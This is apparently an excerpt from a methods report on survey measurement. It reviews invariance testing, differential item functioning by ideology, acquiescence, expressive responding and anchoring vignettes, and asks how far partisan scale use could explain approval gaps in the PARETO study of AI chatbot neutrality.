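Because of this blind spot, passing an invariance test doesn't guarantee a valid comparison. Some social scientists argue that passing isn't necessary either. In *Non invariance an overstated problem with misconceived causes*, Welzel and colleagues (2021) attributed many failures to the arithmetic of scales with fixed ends. When nearly everyone in a country chooses the lowest category, the ratings hardly vary, so the questions can't correlate strongly with one another. The scale may then fail the test even if people there understand the questions exactly as others do. Welzel and colleagues also found that scales that failed could still be related to other variables in the expected ways.

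Kusano and colleagues extended the argument in 2025 using the General System Justification Scale, eight statements about whether a society is fair and works as it should. The scale had failed invariance tests across 30 countries. Yet its unadjusted averages were higher in better-governed countries, with a correlation of 0.60, and adjusting the scores by alignment weakened that relationship. They concluded that the adjustment had removed real differences between societies. In their view, strict invariance is suited to decisions about individuals, such as selecting students or employees, where an unfair question can keep someone from being chosen.

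Defenders of invariance testing reply that agreement with outside measures is weaker evidence than it looks. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, argue that checking scores against outside measures already assumes the scores are comparable. They also dispute Welzel and colleagues' claim that a values scale adds up separate components, as a price index does, so its questions need not reflect a common trait. Fischer, Karl and colleagues, in *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, agree that using a single test mechanically can mislead, but argue that scores can fit a theory and still be biased.

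*The mismeasure of comparability*, a direct reply to Kusano and colleagues, supports this with a simulation modelled on their data. Shifts in thresholds or intercepts generally weakened the correlations between countries' scores and outside measures, but strengthened them when the bias ran in the same direction as the real differences. A high correlation could therefore come partly from the bias it was supposed to rule out. The reply still agrees with the critics that invariance should stop being a precondition for comparison, and proposes studying what causes invariance to fail.

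*Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (2025) offers a compromise that treats invariance as valuable but not strictly necessary for every comparison of combined scores. This is reasonable for AI ratings too, since finding the Pareto frontier requires no comparison between the sides, but comparing levels of approval is more demanding. Using a neutrality score to decide whether a government agency may buy a chatbot is also more like selecting employees than describing cultures, so even the critics' argument favours a strict standard there.

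The critics' alternative would be hard to apply to PARETO because a correlation across thirty countries has thirty data points, while one across two political sides has only two. Researchers could instead check whether approval gaps across the 20 issues are larger where experts judge the AI answers to be more slanted. A strong correlation would suggest that the gaps reflect something in the texts. But adding a constant to every gap doesn't change a correlation, so the result would be the same whether conservatives' ratings were accurate or 0.08 too low on every issue.

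## Do liberals and conservatives use survey scales differently?

Psychologists have compared liberals and conservatives in hundreds of studies, mostly without checking whether the questions work the same way for both groups. Research on religion and open-mindedness shows how this can mislead. Religious people scored very low on questionnaires containing statements such as "Beliefs should always be revised in response to new information or evidence." Brandt and colleagues recount that religious people interpreted these statements very differently from everyone else. When researchers reworded or dropped the statements, the link between religion and closed-mindedness became much weaker.

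### A test of 28 traits

Brandt and colleagues looked for the same problem in questionnaires on 28 traits, from self-esteem to racism. Their study was a registered report, so reviewers assessed the plan before the researchers ran the full analysis. The American data came from 161,058 volunteers who visited a research website between 2004 and 2007. The volunteers answered randomly assigned questionnaires, so each of the 24 American scales had between 3,733 and 3,996 respondents. About 5,100 people from a representative Dutch panel answered each of 11 scales, seven of which measured traits also in the American data.

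Every scale contained at least one question with differential item functioning (DIF) related to people's ideology or how extreme it was. DIF related to left-right ideology affected 50% of the questions in the American data and 37% in the Dutch data. In the American data, the share ranged from none of the questions about agreeableness to 92% of those about social dominance, the preference for some groups to rank above others. DIF also affected American scales with no obvious political content, including 90% of the questions about openness to experience, 60% of those about self-esteem, and 67% of those on a scale meant to detect people who describe themselves too flatteringly.

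These percentages make the differences sound larger than they are, because the test could detect very small ones. With 3,900 respondents, a correlation of about 0.03 is statistically significant (own calculation). Brandt and colleagues also expressed the size of each difference as a correlation, and all were below 0.25. Most were differences in intercepts, which matter most for comparing averages.

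The table shows some estimates before and after correction for DIF. Positive numbers mean the trait is stronger among conservatives or, in the last two rows, among people at both political extremes. We calculated the final column ourselves.

| Trait | Country | Comparison | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-wing authoritarianism | US | Left-right | 4.156 | 3.605 | 13% |
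| Belief in a just world | US | Left-right | 1.31 | 0.946 | 28% |
| Need for cognition (enjoyment of hard thinking) | US | Left-right | −0.604 | −0.265 | 56% |
| Conscientiousness | US | Left-right | 0.399 | 0.389 | 3% |
| Neuroticism | Netherlands | Left-right | −0.168 | −0.135 | 20% |
| Negative feelings | Netherlands | Left-right | 0.165 | 0.114 | 31% |
| Belief in a just world | US | Extremity | −0.327 | −0.088 | 73% |
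| Need for cognition | US | Extremity | 0.462 | −0.007 | About 100% |

After correction, only two left-right differences lost statistical significance, those for neuroticism and negative feelings in the Netherlands, and both were small to begin with. Seven differences related to political extremity also lost significance, all in the American data. No difference became significant after correction, and correction often made differences smaller. Brandt and colleagues therefore suspect that research in this field overstates how much liberals and conservatives differ, although they found its main conclusions fairly secure.

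That is reassuring about whether a difference exists but less so about its size, and judgments of neutrality depend on both. The difference in need for cognition between the American left and right shrank by more than half, but the conclusion about whether a difference exists stayed the same.

### Why ten questions are safer than one

On the six-question scale for belief in a just world, conservatives agreed more than liberals with three of the statements, including "People get what they deserve," even when their overall belief was the same. Correcting for this bias reduced the estimated ideological difference from 1.31 to 0.946, but conservatives still held the belief more strongly. A researcher who had asked only whether people get what they deserve could have overstated the difference even more than the full scale did.

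Corrections usually changed little because the biases within a scale went in both directions. Among the 18 questions on need for cognition, for example, two favoured conservatives and four favoured liberals. Averaging the questions cancels much of this bias. If each question has a bias of about 0.06 on a 0-to-1 scale, and the biases are unrelated, the average of ten questions will typically be off by about 0.02, compared with 0.06 for a single question (own calculation). Brandt and colleagues give a similar warning to researchers who use only a few questions from a longer scale to save space. PARETO's main results use one statement, "I approve of this AI response", so averaging across questions cannot reduce any bias in them.

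Some of the cancelling is also built into the method. The first search for DIF compares each question with all the others, so a question can appear to raise conservatives' ratings only if the rest appear to lower them. Suppose the gaps between conservatives and liberals on three equally sensitive questions are −0.12, −0.06 and −0.03. Measured against the average of the other two, the gaps become −0.075, 0.015 and 0.06, which add up to zero. The sum would still be zero if conservatives had rated every question another 0.10 lower. The cancelling that Brandt and colleagues observed is therefore good evidence about the quirks of particular questions, but provides little evidence about a habit that affects all of them.

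### Tests across the American parties

Later studies comparing Democrats with Republicans have had mixed results. *Measuring conspiracy beliefs among Democrats and Republicans* tested four short questionnaires on 351 Democrats and 339 Republicans. The researchers predicted that all four would reach strict invariance, the most demanding level, but only the General Measure of Conspiracism did. The other three reached only metric invariance, so they can't show which party has stronger conspiracy beliefs. One of those three fitted the data best overall, so a questionnaire can describe people's answers well and still be unsuitable for comparing the parties' averages.

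A new scale for hostility between the parties did better. In *A New Measure of Affective Polarization*, Campos and Federico (2025) asked people how much they agreed with statements about their own party and the other one, such as that members of the other party "live in a different world". They reported scalar invariance, the level needed to compare groups' averages, in surveys of 1,346 and 2,004 Americans.

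The *Online Appendix* (2025) reports that the comparative fit index never fell by more than 0.002, well within the usual limit. A chi-square test rejected one step in each survey, as it often does in large samples. The text presents these figures as results for the final nine-question scale, but the two-group model has 334 degrees of freedom, exactly twice the 167 of the 20-question version. A two-group model of the nine-question scale should have 48. The published results probably belong to the longer version, which makes them weaker evidence for the short one.

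Campos and Federico also discuss feeling thermometers, the usual measure of partisan hostility, on which people rate how warm they feel towards each party. James Druckman and Matthew Levendusky found in 2019 that people felt warmer towards the other party's voters than towards the party itself or its politicians. Someone who rates "the Republican Party" may therefore be thinking mostly of its leaders. The finding doesn't show whether Democrats and Republicans use the thermometer's degrees differently. A similar ambiguity could affect AI surveys if some participants rate the text in front of them and others rate the technology or the companies behind it.

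### Trust in news, science and AI

Questions about trust are more like questions about approval of an AI answer than personality questions are, but most tests of trust questions have not compared liberals with conservatives. Sapir (2022), in *Can we trust measures of trust?*, tested whether questions about trust in the news media work the same way across 28 European countries. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) used an established questionnaire about trust in automation to test whether trust and distrust in AI are two ends of one trait or separate traits. There seems to be no published test of whether questions about approval of AI answers work the same way for liberals and conservatives.

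Research on trust in science shows why such a test would be useful. In *Modeling Attitudes Toward Science*, Hartman, Dieckmann and colleagues (2017) recruited 1,436 people to check for DIF by education, sex and race. They expected trust in science to be related to political ideology, and did not treat ideology as a possible source of DIF. All 41 statements they considered for their scale were critical of science, for example "A lot of scientific theories are dead wrong," so people who readily agree with any statement would look distrustful of science. In PARETO the error would go the other way, because such people would also agree with "I approve of this AI response" and so appear to approve.

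*Support for AI Development* (2024), a close parallel to a single approval question, tracks how far Americans agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" and averages the answers by party each month. Republican support appears to have overtaken Democratic support in December 2024. A constant difference in how the parties use the scale can't easily explain this change, because it would affect every month's gap equally. The size of the gap in any one month is less certain. This suggests that when people rate AI answers, a change in a model's approval gap between two similar surveys is better evidence than the gap in either survey alone.

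### Who agrees too readily?

The most direct evidence on how ideology relates to habitual agreement comes from experiments with reversed statements. In *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023), Hill and Roberts asked 53 questions in six surveys in the United States and China. They randomly showed people either a claim, such as that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, or its negation. If nobody agreed out of habit, the share who agreed with the claim would be about the same as the share who rejected its negation.

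People's answers often depended on whether a statement affirmed or denied a claim. One question asked whether the FBI director had alerted Congress to new emails on Hillary Clinton's server shortly before the 2016 election. About 64% of people accepted the claim when the statement affirmed it, but 22% did when the statement denied it. Some partisan differences in belief were half as large in the reversed version.

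Hill and Roberts found that strong liberals and people who called themselves very conservative were more likely than less ideological people to agree with whatever they were shown. Hill said in an interview with the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, *American Endorsement of Conspiracy Theories Is Smaller Than You Think*, that the researchers did not fully understand this. They might have expected people with strong views to be the least likely to agree so readily.

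If a tendency to agree readily depends on how extreme people are rather than which side they take, it would raise both sides' approval scores in a neutrality test. The gap between them would change only if one side had more strong ideologues than the other, which could easily happen on individual issues.

Hill and Roberts's evidence on education needed correction because they had not noticed that a survey company coded missing education data as −3105 for 14 of the 2,055 people in one survey. With those 14 people removed, the most educated respondents agreed most readily, which contradicted decades of research. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* describes a repeat of the experiment in August 2025 on two survey platforms. On the original platform, support for a claim was about 12 percentage points higher when the statement affirmed it, and educated people again agreed most readily. On a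 better panel, the effect was only 5 points, and education made no difference.

The researchers concluded that careless and dishonest participants had created the link with education. Someone who clicks "true" without reading may also falsely claim a postgraduate degree. Excluding people who failed attention checks did not fully solve the problem. Careless participants may also pick an extreme ideological label at random, which could explain the link with ideology. That link needs to be tested on a better panel before anyone relies on it.

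This could be a concern for PARETO too, because the Berkeley team paid conservatives more to fill their quota. Anyone who falsely claimed to be conservative for the extra 75 cents might also have rated the answers carelessly, which would move conservative averages towards the ratings that careless participants tend to give. There is no evidence that this happened, but researchers could check by comparing participants who joined before and after the pay rise.

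The experiments by Hill and Roberts are an imperfect guide to approval ratings for two reasons. First, Hill and Roberts asked about facts and rumours that many people could not have known, and people may agree by default when they have no idea, whereas PARETO's participants had just read the text they were rating. Second, Hill and Roberts measured only whether people accepted a claim, while PARETO offered five answer categories, so the experiments provide no evidence on whether people prefer "strongly agree" to "agree". Good evidence on whether liberals or conservatives choose extreme answers more often, regardless of content, is even scarcer.

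### Answering for the team

People may also answer survey questions to show support for their party, which researchers call expressive responding. A Republican who knows that unemployment fell under Joe Biden might still answer that it rose. *A Measurement Gap?* (Shen, Sood and Weitzel, 2025) distinguishes this partisan cheerleading from partisan guessing, where people who don't know the answer choose the one that suits their party. Both habits make the parties' knowledge look more different than it is.

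Shen and colleagues tested how much question format affects the partisan gap, meaning how much more often people answer correctly when the truth suits their party than when it doesn't. They randomly assigned 1,253 people, recruited online in 2017, to one of four versions of nine questions on disputed facts, such as Barack Obama's birthplace and the causes of global warming.

| Version of the questions | Partisan gap |
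|---|---|
| No "don't know" option; background facts; a mention that some people believe the wrong answer | 35 points |
| The same, without the mention of what some people believe | 38 points |
| "Don't know" option and a request not to guess added | 21 points |
| The same, without the background facts | 22 points |

Better questions reduced the gap by about 40%, and nearly all of that reduction came with the "don't know" option and the request not to guess. When Shen and colleagues counted only correct answers that people were confident about, the gap halved again. They concluded that guessing by people who don't know the facts matters more than cheerleading. An earlier study that Sood also co-wrote had reached the opposite conclusion. Other researchers doubt that insincere answers explain much of the partisan gap.

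An approval question has no correct answer, so researchers can't detect partisan cheerleading by checking responses against the facts. Participants could still do something similar to partisan guessing. Someone who has skimmed an AI answer and formed no clear view of it still has to choose a response, and may rely on a general impression that AI is "woke" or reliable. PARETO offered "neither agree nor disagree" but no way to say "I can't judge". It also asked people for their own position on the issue before they read the answer, which may have reminded them which side they were on.

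The 40% figure can't be applied directly to approval gaps, because not knowing a fact is different from being indifferent to a text. But it does show that changing the format can remove a large part of a partisan gap without changing anyone's mind. Researchers could test whether this applies to AI answers by giving half of the participants a "can't judge" option, or by asking how sure they are of their rating.

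### What the numbers imply for one approval question

The correlations that Brandt and colleagues reported can be turned into a rough offset on PARETO's scale. Suppose that liberals and conservatives are equally numerous and have the same average approval. If $r$ is the correlation between group and rating among people who approve equally, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the part of the ratings that approval doesn't explain, the offset is

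$$\frac{2r\sigma}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.25 and approval explains half of their variance, $\sigma$ is about 0.18. The table shows the results (own calculation).

| Correlation | Offset in the approval score |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.18 | 0.065 |
| 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.32 | 0.12 |

A quirk in the approval question would need a correlation of 0.32 to produce all of the −0.12 gap for GPT's default answers, which is higher than Brandt and colleagues found for any question. A correlation of 0.18, with conservatives as the stricter raters, would make GPT's default look more equal than the balanced answer on average. That correlation would be unusually large but within the range they found. A correlation of only 0.03 could produce the balanced answer's gap of 0.01, so that gap is weak evidence of which side likes the answer better.

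These figures cover only how one question differs from others on the same scale. They don't include any general tendency among conservatives to rate everything lower, which none of these studies measured.

PARETO could have either more or less bias than the personality scales. The scales with the most DIF tended to be long, with complicated wording and lopsided answers. "I approve of this AI response" is short and clear, and average approval was mostly near the middle of the scale. But social dominance and egalitarianism were among the worst affected scales, and a question about a political text may be more like those than like a question about tidiness.

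The American data are also about 20 years old, and biases found in one setting did not always appear in another. None of the American questions about agreeableness showed DIF by left-right ideology, but 40% of the Dutch ones did. Brandt and colleagues expected DIF to persist in other political periods, though not necessarily in the same questions. The personality results are therefore a better guide to the typical size of such biases than to which side they would favour in PARETO.

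Finally, most people in PARETO held a mixture of liberal and conservative positions, so any difference in how liberals and conservatives use the scale would be smaller between the two sides of an issue. If ideology correlated at 0.6 with people's positions on an issue, an offset of 0.065 between liberals and conservatives would shrink to about 0.04 between the two sides (own calculation). The offset would shrink least on issues where people's positions follow their ideology most closely.

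## Can shared reference examples correct for scale use?

The studies of liberals and conservatives don't rule out that one side rates everything lower. To detect such a habit, researchers need something that both sides should rate the same. For this purpose, King and colleagues designed anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of fictional people. Respondents rate themselves and then the fictional people, using the same question and answer categories. Everyone reads about the same people, so a difference between two groups' ratings of them suggests that the groups use the categories differently.

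Ratings of shared reference examples can show whether a group scores an AI answer lower because it likes the answer less or because it has higher thresholds. Suppose one group scores an answer at 0.50 and another scores it at 0.62, a gap that could also arise if the first group's thresholds were half a standard deviation higher. Both groups then rate a fixed example that has an average latent level of 1 in each group. If higher thresholds explain the gap, the first group will score the example at 0.62 and the second will score it at 0.73. If the first group just likes the AI answer less, both groups will score the example at 0.73 (own calculation).

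### Recoding answers against the examples

King and colleagues tried the method on political efficacy, which they measured by asking how much say people have in getting the government to address issues that interest them. The five answers run from "no say at all" (1) to "unlimited say" (5). Each vignette describes someone who lacks clean drinking water. Alison, who has the most say, supports an opposition candidate who has promised to deal with the problem and looks certain to win. Moses, who has the least, can't vote, believes nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence.

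The simplest correction replaces each person's answer with its position relative to their ratings of the vignettes. Two vignettes give five possible positions: below Moses (1), equal to Moses (2), between the two (3), equal to Alison (4) and above Alison (5). The table shows two invented respondents.

| | Respondent 1 | Respondent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Own say | 4 (a lot) | 3 (some) |
| Moses's say | 2 (little) | 1 (none) |
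| Alison's say | 5 (unlimited) | 2 (little) |
| Recoded answer | 3 (between Moses and Alison) | 5 (above Alison) |

Respondent 1 reports more say, but Respondent 2 has more when measured against the two fixed vignettes. The recoding needs no statistical model, but it loses information when people give several vignettes the same rating. Someone who answers "some say" for themselves, Moses and Alison could be recoded as 2, 3 or 4. Such ties are common because there are only five answer categories.

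If answers were continuous and free of error, two vignettes would also give an exact correction. Write $y$ for a person's own answer, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ for that person's ratings of the lower and higher vignettes. With the vignettes' true levels set at 0 and 1, the person's true level is

$$\mu=\frac{y-z_1}{z_2-z_1}$$

This gives 0.67 for Respondent 1 and 2 for Respondent 2. Offsets and stretches in how each respondent uses the scale cancel out. They also cancel in the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, but that rule relies on each side's best and worst answers, which may not have the shared meaning that vignettes are supposed to have.

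### Letting thresholds vary

King and colleagues also developed a statistical model that makes better use of the data. It extends the ordered probit model by letting each person's thresholds depend on characteristics such as country, age and education. If $V_i$ stands for person $i$'s characteristics, the thresholds are

$$\tau_i^1=\gamma^1V_i,\qquad \tau_i^k=\tau_i^{k-1}+e^{\gamma^kV_i}$$

The exponential keeps each threshold above the one before it. The coefficients $\gamma$ describe how thresholds differ between kinds of people, and the model estimates them mainly from the vignette ratings. It then applies the same thresholds to people's ratings of themselves. Researchers can therefore ask only a random subset of participants to rate the vignettes, which makes a large survey cheaper. One vignette is enough in principle, and King and colleagues found that two or three well-chosen ones provide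 much of the benefit.

Their first test compared 430 people in two Chinese provinces with 551 people in three Mexican provinces in 2002. Mexican voters had recently removed the ruling party in a free election, while China had nothing comparable. Yet the Chinese respondents reported more say in government. An ordinary ordered probit model put them 0.67 standard deviations above the Mexicans, after accounting for age, sex and education. Including the vignettes put them 0.36 standard deviations below the Mexicans. The Chinese respondents had lower thresholds for every category, and 40% of them rated their own say below that of the vignette character Moses.

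The corrected result is more plausible, but there was no independent measure of political efficacy to confirm it. King and colleagues had a better check for eyesight. They asked people in China and Slovakia how much difficulty they had recognising someone across a road, and gave half of each sample an eye test. The ordinary model showed almost no difference between the countries. The vignette model showed that Chinese respondents' vision was worse by 0.46 standard deviations, and the eye test confirmed the direction of this difference. A person with normal sight could see from 10.8 metres what the average Chinese respondent could see from 6 metres, compared with 8.0 metres for the average Slovakian respondent.

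### What the correction assumes

The method depends on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that people apply the same thresholds to the vignettes as to themselves. It fails if, for instance, people who feel inferior to Alison demand more of themselves before they will claim "a lot of say". The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone perceives the situation in a vignette the same way, apart from random error. King and colleagues found a possible failure of this second assumption while testing a question about health. Some people in sub-Saharan Africa thought that anyone who would consider running 20 kilometres must be peculiar or mentally ill, and so less healthy than someone who could run only five.

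Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and O'Donnell (2011), in *Slipping Anchor?*, tested both assumptions on older people in England who had rated their physical and cognitive abilities. If vignette equivalence holds, different kinds of people should perceive the same distance between any two vignettes. To test response consistency, the researchers used detailed objective measures of people's abilities to estimate the thresholds people apply to themselves, and compared these with the thresholds they apply to vignettes. The tests rejected both assumptions for both abilities, although a less demanding test did not reject response consistency for cognition.

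*Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* examined how people aged 50 and over in eight African and Asian countries rated mobility and cognition. Neither assumption held between countries. Within countries, vignette equivalence held in most of the African ones but failed in most of the Asian ones.

The test for vignette equivalence can also miss a violation. If one group perceives every vignette as slightly worse than the other group does, the distances between vignettes stay the same, so the test does not detect the difference. The correction then treats a difference in perception as a difference in thresholds. Invariance tests can miss a uniform shift in the same way.

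Making vignettes more detailed doesn't necessarily help. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, which concerns patients' quality of life, explains that more detail helps people picture the same situation but also makes the fictional patient less like the reader. Readers who can't identify with the patient may judge the patient by a different standard than they apply to themselves. With less detail, readers have to fill in the gaps and may do so from their own lives.

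### Politicians as reference points

Surveys about politics already contain things that everyone rates, such as parties and presidents. Aldrich and McKelvey's scaling method uses them in place of vignettes. Hare, Armstrong and colleagues (2014), in *Using Bayesian Aldrich-McKelvey Scaling to Study Citizens' Ideological Preferences and Perceptions*, write the model as

$$z_{ij}=\alpha_i+\beta_i\zeta_j+u_{ij}$$

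where $z_{ij}$ is where person $i$ places politician $j$ on a scale from liberal to conservative, $\zeta_j$ is the politician's true position and $u_{ij}$ is random error. The shift $\alpha_i$ and the stretch $\beta_i$ describe how person $i$ distorts the scale. Once researchers have estimated these, they can correct the person's placement of themselves by subtracting the shift and dividing by the stretch.

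Suppose the Democratic Party's true position is −1 and the Republican Party's is 1. On a seven-point scale, a Democratic voter puts the Democratic Party at 4, the Republican Party at 7 and herself at 3. A Republican voter puts the Democratic Party at 1, the Republican Party at 4 and himself at 5. Both voters look fairly moderate from their raw ratings. In the model, both have a stretch of 1.5, but the shift is 5.5 for the Democrat and 2.5 for the Republican. Their corrected positions are −1.67 and 1.67, so each is further from the centre than their own party (own calculation).

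Hare and colleagues found this pattern in the 2012 American National Election Study. Democrats and liberals tended to place everyone too far to the right, and Republicans and conservatives too far to the left. Correcting for this made the public look more polarised than people's descriptions of their own politics suggested. If the shifts come from scale use, they are direct evidence that the two parties' supporters use a political scale differently.

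But the model assumes that everyone perceives a given politician the same way, so it must treat any disagreement as distortion or random error. Hare and colleagues illustrate the shifts with two Republicans and two Democrats who complained that their own party was too moderate. They may have been using the scale unusually, or they may really have believed that their party was closer to the centre than other people thought.

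Vignettes can help separate differences in perception from differences in scale use. *Estimating Individuals' Political Perceptions While Adjusting for Differential Item Functioning* (Jessee, 2020) extended the Aldrich-McKelvey model to use vignettes to estimate how each person uses the scale, while allowing perceptions of real politicians to vary. Jessee applied the model to Americans' ratings of the ideology of parties, elected officials and other political actors. Most of the variation came from different perceptions rather than different scale use, contrary to earlier arguments. Democrats and Republicans disagreed strongly about the ideology of Democratic figures and the Supreme Court, but showed no significant difference over Republican politicians or the Republican Party.

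This uneven pattern makes the result more convincing, because any constant difference in scale use that the vignettes failed to remove should also have affected ratings of Republican politicians, unless a real difference happened to cancel it. For AI neutrality, Jessee's result suggests that when the two sides rate the same political text differently, they may well be responding to what they see in it. The evidence is indirect, because Jessee's respondents were describing where politicians stand, whereas people who rate their approval of an answer are judging its quality. Jessee also had to assume that both parties' supporters perceived the vignettes the same way. Simas's *Ideology Through the Partisan Lens* (2017) had earlier applied vignettes to American partisans' use of the ideology scale.

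European research also suggests that people can use a political scale in the same way. Lin and Lee, in *Anchoring vignettes as a diagnostic tool for cross-national (in)comparability of survey measures*, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of nine countries in 2020. Respondents placed three invented parties on an eleven-point scale from left to right. The descriptions gave each party's positions on regulation of the economy, redistribution, the size of government and cultural diversity, and the parties' left-to-right order was the same on all four issues.

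Lin and Lee then calculated how much of the systematic variation in these placements came from the respondents' countries and how much from the parties described. They concluded that scale use differed relatively little between Western European countries, and much less than in the political efficacy data from China and Mexico. In *Anchoring the Experts*, Bakker, Edwards and colleagues (2014) likewise found only limited differences between countries when political experts rated parties. However, two countries can have the same average scale use even if left-wing and right-wing voters within each country use the scale differently.

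### Judging grey circles

Another approach avoids politics. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) used what they call calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everyone. Some were ordinary vignettes about matters such as memory and crime. Others were visual questions, in which few people have a personal or political stake. Participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how dark a circle was, how curved a line was, or how large a region was on a map of a fictional continent.

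The main analysis covered 3,358 Americans, who answered 18 calibration questions and 33 questions about their well-being. People who gave higher ratings to the pictures also tended to report higher well-being, but the correlation was only 0.12, compared with 0.39 for the vignettes. The vignettes may capture more of the rating habits that affect answers about well-being, or people may have imagined themselves in the situations described and answered partly about their own lives. To discourage this, the researchers tried asking about other people's lives instead of "your" life, but the correlations barely changed.

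Benjamin and colleagues describe each person's general scale use with a shift and a stretch, as Aldrich and McKelvey did. The shifts had a standard deviation of about 8 points out of 100. The stretches mostly lay between 0.4 and 1.6, so if the average person rated two things 10 points apart, one person could rate them 4 points apart and another 16. About three-fifths of the variation in scale use was general, and the rest was specific to a topic. Roughly half of the variation in shifts and nearly 90% of the variation in stretches persisted over a typical gap of seven weeks.

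Most of these differences were between individuals and would average out in a comparison of large groups. Characteristics such as age, income, education and religiousness together explained only 7% of the variation in shifts. If political side alone explained 7%, the average shifts of two equally large sides would differ by about 4 points out of 100 (own calculation). On PARETO's scale that is 0.04, or a third of the gap for GPT's default answers. Benjamin and colleagues used sliders but found similar relationships when the well-being questions had only a few answer categories.

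The size of the offset may also depend on the answer. Many demographic groups gave similar ratings to calibration questions that averaged near 70, but their ratings diverged on questions that averaged near 55. If the same were true of AI answers, scale use would matter less for the well-liked balanced answers than for answers that argue against the reader. Adding one constant to all conservative scores would then correct some of them too much and others too little.

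In Benjamin and colleagues' results, adjusting for general scale use hardly changed how life satisfaction was related to demographic characteristics, but it changed several of the relationships for anxiety. It also brought people's slider ratings of their own height closer to their height in ordinary units, which suggests that the adjustment removes real error. But the researchers acknowledge that it can't remove the part of scale use that is specific to a topic. Vignettes about the topic itself could, but they are the ones that people are most likely to see differently.

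### A set of examples for AI answers

This trade-off is more severe for AI neutrality. The simplest approach would be to have everyone rate a few fixed AI answers on political issues. But approval of an answer about abortion depends on the reader, unlike a patient's level of eyesight. The two sides may also see different things in the answer, as in the hostile media effect. Treating their disagreement about these examples as a difference in scale use would remove real differences in approval from the ratings of every other answer.

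Nonpolitical examples have the opposite weakness. Both sides should approve equally of good advice about removing a wine stain, but they may be stricter, more extreme or more loyal to their side when the subject is abortion.

A little algebra shows how these problems affect a correction. Let $G$ be the approval gap for the AI answer being tested and $R$ the gap for the reference example. Each combines a real difference in approval, $\delta$ or $\delta_0$, with a difference in scale use, $a$ or $b$. Subtracting one gap from the other gives

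$$G-R=\delta+(a-b)-\delta_0$$

The correction is exact if $a = b$ (response consistency) and $\delta_0 = 0$ (vignette equivalence). Suppose the gap is −0.12 for the AI answer and −0.04 for the example. The corrected gap is then −0.08, and the table shows how far the real gap could be from that value.

| What the example does | $\delta_0$ | $a$ | $b$ | Real gap, $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | 0 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.08 |
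| The example reveals only half of the offset | 0 | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Conservatives really do like the example less, and scale use is the same | −0.04 | 0 | 0 | −0.12 |

No single example can show which row is right. A better design would combine examples that are likely to fail in different ways, such as these.

| Example | What participants rate | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Household advice | Three AI answers about a wine stain: clear and correct; correct but padded; about the wrong fabric | People rate political answers by a different standard |
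| Local dispute | A balanced AI answer on whether a town should replace traffic lights with a roundabout | One side likes two-sided answers more |
| Described readers | How far three fictional readers would agree with "I approve of this AI response" | People judge others by a different standard from their own |

The described readers are the closest to King and colleagues' method, because each has a fixed reaction. Sam saves the answer to reuse. Alex finds it useful but has to look up something it left out. Kim stops halfway through and asks a different chatbot. Participants would learn that all three share their position on the issue, since King and colleagues advise making the people in vignettes seem like the respondent in every other way. If conservatives thought that Alex would tick "neither" and liberals thought "agree", conservatives would seem to have a higher threshold for agreement,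 but they might instead take a missing detail more seriously, perhaps because they suspect that the AI left it out on purpose.

If conservatives trusted AI less, they might also give lower ratings to the household examples, even to advice about stains. Subtracting that real difference as if it came from scale use would make the political answers look more neutral than they were. To test for distrust, researchers could tell a random half of participants that a person wrote the advice, and ask everyone about "this answer" instead of "this AI response". A gap between the political groups would point to distrust if it appeared only among participants who believed an AI wrote the advice, and would fit a difference in scale use better if it appeared in both halves. A few of Benjamin and colleagues' visual questions could check this further.

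The examples should also be neither excellent nor terrible. King and colleagues explain that a vignette is most informative when its level falls between the two groups' thresholds, because the groups then choose different categories. If everyone strongly approves of the good advice about stains, researchers learn almost nothing from it about who is slower to tick "agree". King and Wand (2007), in *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses*, developed methods for evaluating and choosing vignettes, which researchers could apply to a larger set of examples in a pilot study.

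The order of the questions matters too. King and colleagues recommend asking for people's own assessments first, then showing the vignettes in random order. Lin and Lee put their invented parties first so that respondents would have the same policies in mind when they placed themselves, citing experiments in Hopkins and King's *Improving Anchoring Vignettes* (2010). For AI answers, showing the examples last is probably safer. Benjamin and colleagues mention research showing that a rating depends on the range of other things people are asked to rate, so a useless answer about stains could make the next political answer look better.

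Even good examples would leave considerable uncertainty. If 1,000 people on each side rated one example, and ratings had a standard deviation of 0.25, the margin of error on the gap between the sides would be about 0.02. If all 7,434 participants in PARETO had rated it, the margin would be about 0.01 (own calculations). Margins of this size are small enough to show whether scale use could explain much of GPT's gap of 0.12, but too large to establish which side likes the balanced answer more.

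The examples would therefore be more useful for estimating a range of possible offsets than for correcting scores exactly. If the household advice, the local dispute and the described readers all produced a gap of about −0.04, a general offset of that size would be the simplest explanation, because otherwise each example would have to be off by the same amount for a different reason. If the gaps ranged from 0 to −0.08, researchers could report each AI answer's result at both ends of the range. In PARETO's averages, the balanced answer would be more equal than GPT's default at one end and less equal at the other.

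## How much of the measured AI gap could be scale use?

PARETO's participants didn't rate any anchoring vignettes, but the single-side answers they rated can serve a similar purpose. GPT-5.4 wrote the liberal and conservative answers from the same prompt, with only the position changed. If the two answers are otherwise equivalent, conservatives reading the conservative case are in the same situation as liberals reading the liberal case. A difference between their scores would then suggest that the two groups use the scale differently.

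We calculated the estimates in this section from the published averages. No reanalysis or critique of PARETO seems to have appeared since Stray and colleagues released it in May 2026.

### An estimate from mirrored answers

| What people read | Conservative side | Liberal side | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case for their own side | 0.74 | 0.75 | −0.01 |
| The case for the opposing side | 0.47 | 0.48 | −0.01 |

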